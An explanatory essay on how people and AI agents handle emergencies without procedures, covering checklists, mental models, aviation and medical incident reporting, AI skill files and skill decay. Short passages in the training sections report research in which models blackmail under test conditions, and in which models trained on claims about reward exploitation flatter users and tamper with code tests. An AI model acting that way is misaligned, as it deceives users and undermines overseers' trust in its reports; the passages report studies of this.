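Many developers now store procedures as "skills", which are instruction files, each with a name and a short description. The agent sees the descriptions and opens a file if it judges the skill relevant. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, gave three models 82 tasks along with the skills the tasks required, then added irrelevant ones. The agents opened 73.6% of the relevant files with no extra skills and 27.4% with 1,000 extra. In about half of the runs with 1,000 extra skills,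 they opened no files.

The agents rarely opened the wrong file. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full library, without doing the task, they picked out 73.9% of the relevant ones. They could recognise the right procedure but often failed to open it while working, much like a clinical team that leaves the checklist on the wall unread. In a remedy similar to the clinical one, a separate step chose up to five skills before the work began, and one model's success rate with 1,000 extra skills rose from 42.7% to 58.5%.

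A harder case is a library that does not contain the right procedure. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested this with 84 tasks and a collection of about 34,000 skills. The model Claude Opus 4.6 did worse as the conditions became more realistic:

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% |
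| The right skills, opened only if the agent chooses | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| The agent searches a collection that includes the right skills | 40.1% |
| The agent searches a collection without the right skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Without a procedure written for the task, Claude kept only three of the 20 percentage points it had gained from the right skills. Two other models scored slightly lower than they had with no skills (19.8% against 21.8%, and 19.7% against 20.5%). Those differences are small, but Liu, Ji and colleagues suggest that the weaker models wasted effort on instructions that did not fit. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10% of cases where they had skills. Some followed it mechanically after its assumptions no longer held, as the crew of flight 1549 might have done if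 the captain had kept to the printed order.

These success rates will soon be out of date, because newer models have already surpassed most of those tested. But better models will not prevent every failure, because some of the faults are in the procedures. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) describes how business procedures leave out what experienced staff know, such as where to find a manager's ID for an expense that needs approval. Emergency procedures probably have similar gaps, and an agent that first encounters a gap during an emergency may have nobody to ask.

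*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends that every skill state when it does not apply, which would serve the same purpose as a gate in a pilot's checklist. Such a statement can stop an agent from following the wrong procedure, but the agent still needs the right one. If none exists, the agent has to work out what to do from what it knows, as the crew of United flight 232 did from their knowledge of the aircraft.

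## Understanding how the system works

People who have no procedure to follow may recognise the situation as similar to others they have handled and do what usually works. They may instead use their knowledge of how the system works to reason from causes to effects.

### Recognising a familiar pattern

Fire commanders rely heavily on recognition. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced commanders about unusual incidents that had demanded expertise, and examined 156 of their decisions. In more than 80% of them, the commander had recognised a typical kind of situation and gone straight to the usual action for it. Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision-making. They found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of the decisions. According to Gary Klein's website, the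 main claim of the recognition-primed model is that experienced people can produce a plausible option as the first one they consider.

Commanders can still check that option by imagining what would happen if they took it, which requires some knowledge of causes. The evidence comes from people's memories of their own decisions, and they may have forgotten options they rejected. The figures also don't show how often the first option was good.

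Recognition can help even when the situation is not what it seems. Klein later described a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for one. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire was in a basement he did not know about. He did not need to know the cause, because leaving was the right response to almost any explanation, but a pilot whose controls have failed cannot leave.

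### Learning the mechanism of a control panel

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested what people gain from knowing how a machine works. Forty people learned to make a light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights. All learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

Half of the participants first learned that the panel fired the "phasers" of the starship in *Star Trek*. A diagram showed them how power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could supply the phasers, and they had to pass a quiz on it. The other half learned the procedures by rote. In a second experiment, ten new participants had to work out the procedures for themselves, five with the diagram and five without.

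| What the researchers measured | Taught the mechanism | Not taught the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Use of a shortcut after a week, when one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Actions tried per malfunction when working out procedures, first round | 9.2 | 23.1 |
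| The same, final round | 8.4 | 8.2 |

Learning the mechanism took 1,141 seconds and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. At that rate, the time saved would have equaled the time spent learning after about fifteen procedures. The accuracy advantage had also shrunk after a week.

The largest benefit came when people had to invent a procedure. Those without the diagram eventually found equally good procedures by trial and error, but they needed about two and a half times as many actions in the first round. Extra attempts are harmless on a laboratory panel, but in an emergency they use up time, and some may make the damage worse.

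Knowing the mechanism did not always help. In one malfunction, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the phasers and trying the other accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway, including about 80% of those who had learned the mechanism. Those who knew the mechanism were also more likely to decide that the device was broken without pressing the firing button to check.

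Kieras's follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, concluded that people benefited from information that let them infer the exact steps, and that general principles and the overall purpose of a device were not important. For a pilot, this suggests that knowing which pump supplies which control surface is more useful in an emergency than knowing the theory of hydraulics.

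### Adaptive expertise

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who understand why the procedures work and can change them or invent new ones. Adaptive expertise is an appealing goal for emergency training, but teaching theory does not reliably produce it.

In a 1977 experiment by Andrew Shepherd and colleagues, trainees learned to diagnose faults from the control panel of a chemical plant. Trainees taught the theory of the plant did no better on new faults than those given no explanation, and trainees taught rules for diagnosis did better than both. Nancy Morris and William Rouse reviewed research on troubleshooting in 1985 and found that teaching theory alone was not an effective way to train good troubleshooters.

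Results from medicine are more favourable. In a 2005 study by Nicole Woods and colleagues, some students learned only the symptoms of diseases, while others also learned why the diseases cause those symptoms. Both groups diagnosed cases about equally well at first, but a week later the students who had learned the causes did better. The causal explanation may have helped them reconstruct details they had forgotten.

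These studies support teaching people how a system works when that knowledge lets them work out what to do or helps them remember it, and giving them practice in using it. They do not support expecting people to improvise better just because a course includes more theory. None of the studies put people under the stress of a real emergency, which probably makes causal reasoning harder.

### United 232

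United flight 232 was flying from Denver to Chicago with 296 people on board when it lost its hydraulics at 37,000 feet. The pilots could steer only with engine thrust. To turn right, they added power to the left engine, which swung the nose right and made the right wing drop. The engines hung below the wings, so adding thrust to both raised the nose.

Controlling height was harder, because the aircraft kept rising and sinking in a slow cycle. When the nose dropped and the speed rose, the pilots had to add power to raise the nose again, although pilots habitually reduce power when an aircraft speeds up. They needed to know how thrust affected the nose, and they had to find the right amount of thrust by trial and error.

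The crew had help from Dennis Fitch, an instructor on the same type of aircraft who was travelling as a passenger. He took over the throttles, which left the three crew members free for other work. Some accounts say he had tried flying on thrust alone in a simulator, so he may have had some relevant practice. The crew also had about 44 minutes between the engine failure and the landing at Sioux City, Iowa, compared with about three and a half minutes for the crew of US Airways flight 1549.

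The right wing hit the ground first and the aircraft broke up. 112 people died, one of them a month later, and 184 survived. The NTSB later had other pilots attempt the landing in a simulator. It concluded that touching down at a chosen point and speed was largely a matter of chance, and that airlines could not usefully train crews to do it.

The crew's understanding of the aircraft, a spare pilot and time explain how the aircraft reached the airport better than how many people survived the landing, where luck mattered more. It was daylight, the weather was good, an Air National Guard unit was on duty at the airport, and local hospitals had extra staff because they were changing shifts.

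### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, burst about four minutes after leaving Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged wiring, fuel lines and one of the two hydraulic systems. The aircraft's computer displayed dozens of failure messages, many with a checklist. The crew of flight 232 had no procedure to follow, but the Qantas pilots had so many that they spent about 50 minutes working through them.

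The pilots did not follow every checklist. One called for moving fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft, but they suspected the fuel system was leaking and left the fuel where it was. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he stopped trying to keep track of everything that had failed and asked what still worked. He could then think of the A380 as a much simpler aircraft with enough working parts to fly. Before landing, the crew tested how the aircraft handled at low speed.

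The flight deck held five pilots instead of the usual three, because one captain was being assessed and another was supervising the assessment. Two of them could calculate the landing distance while the others flew and dealt with the messages. The aircraft still had three engines, some working hydraulics and enough fuel to stay up for almost two hours. It stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt.

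Luck helped here too. The fragments missed the cabin, and a fire in one of the fuel tanks went out by itself. The crew's judgement probably mattered most when they decided which instructions not to follow. If the damage had been a little worse, the same judgement might have made no difference.

Both flights are famous partly because they ended comparatively well. The crew of Japan Airlines flight 123 also steered with engine thrust after losing all their hydraulics in 1985. They kept the aircraft flying for about half an hour, but it had also lost most of its tail fin, and 520 of the 524 people on board died. A training course that studied only the successes would make improvisation look more reliable than it is.

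### Does an AI model learn the law or the pattern?

An AI model can make good predictions without having learned the causes behind them, and astronomy is a convenient field for testing whether it has learned them. Johannes Kepler's description of planetary orbits as ellipses is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also applies to problems other than orbits.

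Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. When they looked for the formula that best matched the model's answers, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. A simple comparison program that received the masses, positions and velocities directly gave answers that matched Newton's law every time.

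Models trained on the board game Othello behaved similarly. Almost all their moves were legal, but when Vafa and colleagues trained them to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal. They had learned enough for their usual task, and ordinary performance tests can't show more than that.

One of the two main replies, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), argues that the model's design was at fault. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu's team used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, added small errors to the training data to make the model more stable, and varied how much of the orbit the model was given.

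When given a planet's last 100 positions, the model learned quantities that describe an ellipse, as Kepler had. When given only the last two, it learned the gravitational force almost exactly. But the version given 100 positions made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. Developers who choose the model with the best predictions could therefore end up with the one that represents the causes less well. Liu and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that the version that learned the force would cope better with situations unlike its training.

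Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test damaged the model's knowledge. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged, and used a simple formula to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, their estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, where 1 is a perfect match. When the model was trained further, as Vafa's team had done, the correlation fell to 0.05. The extra training data contained stars of only one mass, and the model had lost some of its information about speed and distance.

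This is good evidence that the model contained more physics than Vafa's test revealed, but it doesn't show that the model used that information to make its predictions. Vafa's result is still a practical warning, because developers often adapt a general model to a new job by training it further on a small set of examples. If those examples are all alike, the model may lose knowledge it would need in an unusual case.

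*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared five model designs on eight kinds of physical system under 25 sets of test conditions. More complex data and larger models helped in some conditions, but the models were still not consistently reliable in situations unlike those they were trained on.

### From proofs to emergencies

AI systems can reason from principles in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released the proof in November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A system that had only memorised the form of earlier proofs could not have produced a valid proof of this conjecture.

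An emergency lacks several conditions that make this possible. A mathematician starts from premises known to be true, and a computer can reject a wrong step before it does any harm. A pilot has to infer the state of the aircraft from instruments that may be faulty, and cannot undo a bad control movement. Emergencies also leave little time. According to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve another famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow. That is about 1,500 times as long as the crew of flight 1549 had.

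Perception alone can be a serious obstacle. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three AI systems that learn to predict the results of their actions. The tasks were simple, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some systems scored well even though their internal predictions were poor only a few steps ahead. All three predicted less accurately from camera images than from exact measurements, and in the cart task their image-based predictions drifted from the true motion within 0.6 seconds.

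The systems could usually work out positions from images, but they were worse at speeds, and their errors were largest when things moved fast. A system may therefore make its worst predictions in an emergency, when accurate ones matter most. The systems were small and the tasks deliberately simple, so the results do not rule out larger systems doing better. It is still unclear whether the reasoning that works in mathematics can also work within seconds, using incomplete and unreliable measurements.

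### Rules and reasons in training

Developers also have to decide whether to teach a model rules or the reasons behind them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company uses it in training. It notes that clear rules make behaviour predictable and violations easy to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. But rules cannot anticipate every situation. Anthropic therefore generally favours judgement, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions and tries to explain the rules it sets.

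In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement instead of following "rigid checklists". The comparison fits much professional work but is weaker for emergencies, where surgical teams missed far fewer steps with a checklist than without one. The constitution also recommends clear rules when mistakes are serious enough to make predictability critical, or when individual judgement may not be robust enough, and many emergencies meet both conditions.

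Anthropic also expects a few well-understood rules, combined with judgement, to carry over to new situations better than unexplained rules. Its own experiments give some support. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, training on examples of good behaviour reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same examples reduced it to 3%.

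A model that behaves badly less often on one test may not have learned the principle behind it. Anthropic found that training on situations close to the test could reduce bad behaviour there without improving results on separate tests. Training on conversations in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas carried over better, although those conversations looked nothing like the tests. Pilots can similarly pass a familiar check but struggle when the same failure takes another form.

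Other researchers have tested models on principles they did not see in training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive at the time of use. In paired comparisons on new principles, the trained models' answers won 67% to 87% of the time against those of models that had only been prompted to reflect. The benefit extended to medical and financial principles. But these comparisons, like Anthropic's tests, concern what a model writes or chooses when it has time to reason, so they provide little evidence about emergencies that require action within seconds.

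The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme that tested how explanations affect what models learn from examples. The researchers trained models on texts that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then trained all the models on identical examples of those preferences. The models then expressed different values on unrelated subjects, such as art and transport, depending on the reasons in their training texts. Anthropic also reports that models trained on the explanations alone carried the values over less well than models trained on both.

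## Learning from other people's emergencies

Some accounts of United flight 232 say that Dennis Fitch had tried steering with the throttles in a simulator because he had read about the crash of Japan Airlines flight 123. If so, this was vicarious learning, learning from events that happened to others, through reports, case reviews or stories. Most people have no other way to learn from rare emergencies.

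Before one crew's emergency can help another, somebody has to report it, investigate it, draw a lesson from it and tell the people who need to know. Training or equipment then has to change, and people have to behave differently the next time. The process can fail at any of these steps.

### The near miss before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles airport in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

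Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016) identifies the airline as United. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The NTSB investigated the crash, and its members disagreed over whether the crew or air traffic control was more at fault. The FAA could act without settling that question. It told pilots to keep to their last assigned altitude until they reached a charted part of the approach, and it required airliners to carry an alarm that warns of approaching ground. The rule works only if pilots remember it, but the alarm also protects crews who have never heard of the accident. The FAA also set up a way for crews to report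 near misses to the whole industry.

### Persuading people to report

People who have made a dangerous mistake have good reason to keep quiet, especially if the agency collecting the reports can suspend their licence. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976. Pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and others send in a form describing what happened. NASA returns the strip of the form with the sender's name as proof of reporting, keeps no copy of the strip, and removes any other details that could identify the people involved.

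FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the sender gets in return. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years
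- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no such protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has sent about 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, roughly one for every 280 reports. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

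The reports provide many examples but are a poor measure of how often things go wrong. NASA does not verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and the waiver gives people the most reason to report when they may have broken a rule. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and mechanics sent 260, but these counts are weak evidence of how many mistakes each group makes. NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable", but credits the system with contributing to crew teamwork training and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation at critical stages of a flight.

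Hospitals fail to record many of the events they could learn from. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the care of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, and found harm in 299 cases. It then asked the hospitals what they had done about 266 of these events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports the result, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the figures. Hospitals had failed to record 49% of the events, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had. They had recorded the remaining 94 events. Of 48 recorded events with enough information to follow, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11.

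If those 48 are typical, about 8% of the harm events led to any change, or 12% if hospitals did record all the unclear ones. Hospitals most often failed to record an event because staff did not consider it harm. They were no more likely to record severe events than temporary ones, so the missing half included serious cases as well as minor ones. Recording has improved since 2012, when HHS OIG found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events.

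Events can go unreported even when reporting is compulsory. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of 94 recorded events, hospitals were required to report 15 to outside authorities but reported only five.

### Drawing the right lesson

Investigators know how an event ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of cases. Each case came in two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Reviewers who decide that somebody was careless may then recommend more care, which gives the next team little guidance.

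A lesson can also be too narrow or too broad. *Toward Scalable Patient Safety Training* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a textbook case in which a nurse gave a patient a blue wristband, thinking it meant an allergy, but it meant "do not resuscitate", and the patient died. The lesson "blue does not mean allergy" would help only in hospitals that use the same colours, and "communicate better" is too vague to act on. Using the same colours in every hospital would prevent the mistake in more places, including among staff who move between hospitals. Hu and colleagues built a simulation in which trainees interview five AI-generated members of the team and write up the causes, but they have not yet tested whether it makes people better investigators.

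Hospital doctors often review deaths and complications in morbidity and mortality conferences, regular meetings where a team presents a case and colleagues discuss what to do differently. These discussions do not always cover mistakes. Edgar Pierluissi and colleagues observed 332 case presentations at American teaching hospitals and reported in 2003 that 42% of the surgical cases included an error that had caused harm, compared with 18% of the internal medicine cases.

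The evidence that these conferences improve patients' outcomes is weak. Studies tend to measure attendance, doctors' opinions of the meetings or the number of actions agreed on. The effect on outcomes would be hard to measure in a single department, because deaths from any one kind of error are rare and a department that reforms its conference is often changing other things too.

### From a report to a habit

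Like TWA 514, the Three Mile Island accident followed a similar event elsewhere. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators also cut back the emergency water, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send operators clearer instructions. The company still had not done so when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island 18 months later.

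American nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. Its staff screen events from all the plants and send out the important ones with recommendations. When they visit a plant to evaluate it, they check whether it has acted on the recommendations.

The American fire service has a similar programme without the enforcement. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigates firefighters' deaths and mails its reports to about 30,000 fire departments, which do not have to act on them. *Fire Fighter Fatality Investigation and Prevention Program* (Peterson, Witt and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2006 survey of departments that received 1,751 replies, mostly from fire chiefs.

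| What the departments reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The officer replying had read a NIOSH death report in the past year | 53.3% |
| The department passed NIOSH information on to its firefighters | 60.7% |
| It used the information in training | 44.2% |
| It had updated written procedures because of NIOSH recommendations | 34.9% |
| It required seat belts in emergency vehicles | 84.2% |
| Its firefighters wore them always or most of the time | 54.9% |

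Firefighters already know what seat belts are for, so another report is unlikely to close the gap between the last two rows. The true gap may be wider, because chiefs were describing their own departments and nearly half of those surveyed did not reply. On another recommendation, 84.2% said they routinely put one person in command at a building fire. But in four of Peterson and colleagues' six discussion groups, firefighters said many people still worked on their own initiative.

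Some departments use the reports more actively. One training officer assigns trainees reports on different deaths, and they have to answer six questions about their incident and present it to the class.

### Whether people learn from others' failures

The most direct test is *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006), in which 59 experienced firefighters training to command incidents read case histories. One group read about commanders whose errors had severe consequences. The other read the same cases with the errors and consequences removed. The results gave some support to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from their successes. The study was small and measured performance in training, so it doesn't show that the stories changed what anyone did at a fire.

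Records of real work cover many more cases but are harder to interpret. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, used ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts and 6,516 minimally invasive operations. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital. The researchers related the probability of death, *p*, to four running totals:

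ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₁(own successes) + β₂(own failures) + β₃(colleagues' successes) + β₄(colleagues' failures) + adjustments

Colleagues here are the other heart surgeons at the same hospital, and the estimates adjust for the patient's health, the surgeon, the hospital and the date. In the 2012 working-paper version, each failure by a colleague was associated with about 3.5% lower odds that a surgeon's patient would die (coefficient −0.0354). Each of the surgeon's own failures was associated with about 19% higher odds, and each success with about 0.7% lower odds. KC et al. suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck but can see what a colleague did wrong.

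The finding about colleagues' failures is fairly weak, since it was significant only at the 10% level. Failures at other hospitals had no significant effect. That fits the story of United's warning, but the test could easily have missed an effect. Adjusting for date removes the effect of anything that influenced all the surgeons in the same month, including news of a death that they had all heard.

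Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) found a similar benefit from failure in companies and agencies that launch rockets. They learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes that launch failures are high-profile and hard to conceal. Few would therefore have gone unreported.

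However, the usual way of analysing such records can show learning where there is none. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates this with random data in which every attempt has a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before. For any given number of past failures, the data are a run of successes ending in one failure, so the failure always comes when the success total is highest. As a result, successes wrongly appear to make failure more likely, and failures appear to make it less likely. The analysis correctly showed no effect in fewer than 1% of 1,000 random datasets.

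The paper lists the rocket study and a study of heart surgeons among those that use this method. The bias cannot explain why surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it would make them appear to do better. It applies less directly to colleagues' failures, since the total of colleagues' failures excludes the surgeon's own operations. But a running total that can only rise may still make chance patterns look significant.

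In the paper, the usual method showed apparent learning in American liver transplants that was only about half as strong as in random data. A safer method tests whether a death affects the next few operations. Across more than 111,000 transplants, when a patient died within a day of surgery, the risk of another such death in the next transplant at the same centre was about 0.7 percentage points higher than the base of roughly 1%. This test would miss slow improvement, and the records did not identify the surgeons.

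A recent failure may also disrupt a team before anyone has had time to learn from it. In *The effect of failure on performance over time*, Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020) found that recent failures harmed heart surgeons' performance, but less so in teams whose members were used to working together.

### Stating a lesson and acting on it

Language models' training data includes many public accident reports. Most models can explain that the crew of Air France flight 447 should have lowered the nose, but an agent that can state a lesson may not apply it during a task. The agents that recognised the right instruction files but did not open them while working had a similar problem.

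Part of the difficulty may be how models store facts. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts and found that the models usually could not answer questions that reversed the order in which they had learned a fact. A model that had learned "X composed Y", for example, usually could not say who composed Y. Accident reports often name the accident before they describe the signs, but in an emergency the system sees the signs first and has to recall what they meant. This is probably less of a problem for famous accidents, because people have retold them in many ways.

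Berglund and another group of colleagues also tested whether descriptions alone can change what a model does. They trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one that always replied in German, without giving examples of the replies. A model later asked to act as that chatbot could do so only if its training had included many rewordings of the description. A minor incident with only one report in a database would be much harder to learn from in this way.

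Descriptions of bad behaviour can also encourage it. In January 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models on invented documents that claimed, without demonstrations, that Claude often exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The models became more inclined to flatter users and occasionally tampered with the tests that checked their code. Documents making the opposite claim had no such effect. Standard further training removed the most serious behaviour. In 2026, Cameron Tice and colleagues found a similar effect at an earlier stage of training. More text about misbehaving AI led to more misbehaviour, while text about well-behaved AI reduced it.

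These experiments concern how an AI system sees its own character, so they may not carry over to skills such as handling an engine failure. But they are a reason to be careful about training a model on raw accident reports. The firefighters in Joung's study seem to have benefited from reading about errors, whereas a model trained to predict text could learn to repeat them. Developers may be able to reduce this risk by adding examples of the correct response.

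### Looking up past incidents

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and add relevant past incidents to its input when a new situation arises. Software compares a description of the situation with stored cases and selects the closest matches. In 2025, Siru Ouyang and colleagues described a system of this kind called ReasoningBank. After each task, an agent writes short lessons about what worked or failed, and it retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. Agents did better when the store included lessons from failures as well as successes.

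The tasks were mostly web browsing and software repair, where a poor match wastes some effort. In an emergency, a poor match could be dangerous, because two situations can look alike and need opposite responses. A search for "shaking at high altitude", for example, could return cases of excessive speed as well as stalls.

The search also depends on which incidents have been recorded. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020 and was modelled on aviation's records, had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. Its editors rely mainly on news coverage, so it over-represents failures that journalists notice. News stories seldom include the software version or the data that an engineer would need to reproduce the fault. The database cannot offer companies anything like the FAA's waiver, and a company that volunteers details of a failure may help its competitors or people who want to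 sue it.

Regulators can require reports instead. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives large AI developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state. Rules like these mostly produce reports of harm or serious danger and are less likely to capture near misses like United's.

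### From one car to the whole fleet

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. The company began installing a fix nine days after the crashes, finished in mid-January, and then filed a recall covering 444 vehicles.

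When a self-driving car has an emergency, other cars running the same software don't benefit until engineers have found the cause and tested a correction. This process has clear advantages over learning from people's accounts, because the car records what its sensors detected, while a person may hide a mistake. But somebody has to notice that the recording matters, which is easy after a collision and much harder after a near miss that the software classified as normal driving.

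Investigators of a human error can only argue about what a different decision would have led to. Waymo's engineers can replay the recording with new software and see what the car would have done, although the result depends on how realistically the simulator models everyone else on the road. They still have to decide how many situations a correction should cover. If it covers only pickups towed backwards, it won't help with a boat on a trailer, but if it makes the car drive cautiously around every vehicle at an odd angle, the car might get stuck behind parked cars.

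Once engineers install an update, every car runs it, whereas a firefighter can know the seat belt rule and still not wear one. An update can still fail to fix the problem, as happened with a recall of Waymo's cars over their behaviour around school buses. It can also make the car worse at something else, so engineers have to retest ordinary driving as well as the situation that went wrong.

The update also reaches only one company's cars. Waymo's recall notice made the towed-pickup fault public, but a competitor cannot install Waymo's correction in its own software. The competitor's engineers would have to read the notice, build a similar scene and test whether their cars make the same mistake.

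## How emergency skills fade and how they are kept

What people learn from a drill or from someone else's accident helps them in an emergency only if they have retained it. Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill during a period when a person does not use it.

### Measuring the loss

Researchers test people at the end of training and again after a gap. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

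*d* = (average after the gap − average at the end of training) / standard deviation

If *d* is −1, someone who was average at the end of training now performs at a level that would have ranked about 16th from the bottom in a group of 100 at that time.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 1,344 such results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. The loss grew by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and by 0.06 for speed and for scores that mixed the two. Half of what people had gained in training was gone after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the article, gives the decline in steps:

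| Time without regular use | Accuracy gain left | Speed gain left | Mixed gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 months | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 months | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 months | None | 12% | 16% |

The best-known earlier estimate comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. They found a loss of about one standard deviation after six months to a year, and 1.3 after longer gaps, though only three results covered more than a year. They also found a loss of one standard deviation within the first week. Tatel repeated the analysis using only physical skills from the same period and found a first-week loss in accuracy of 0.13 standard deviations. Some of the studies in the 1998 analysis asked people to memorise nonsense syllables, which may explain much of the difference.

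### What the rates imply for refreshers

Suppose that each refresher restores a skill completely and that an emergency is equally likely on any day. Tatel's decline is a straight line, so the average level between two refreshers is the level at the halfway point. With yearly refreshers, people would keep an average of 52% of their accuracy gain, and 20% just before the next refresher. Refreshers every six months would raise those figures to 68% and 52%. Quarterly refreshers would raise the average only to about 75%, but people would never fall below 68%.

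By this measure, some professional training schedules look far too sparse. American reactor operators practise fifteen of their listed events on a two-year cycle, and British airlines can spread training for the major system failures over three years. At the average rate of decay, trainees would lose the accuracy they gained in training soon after 15 months.

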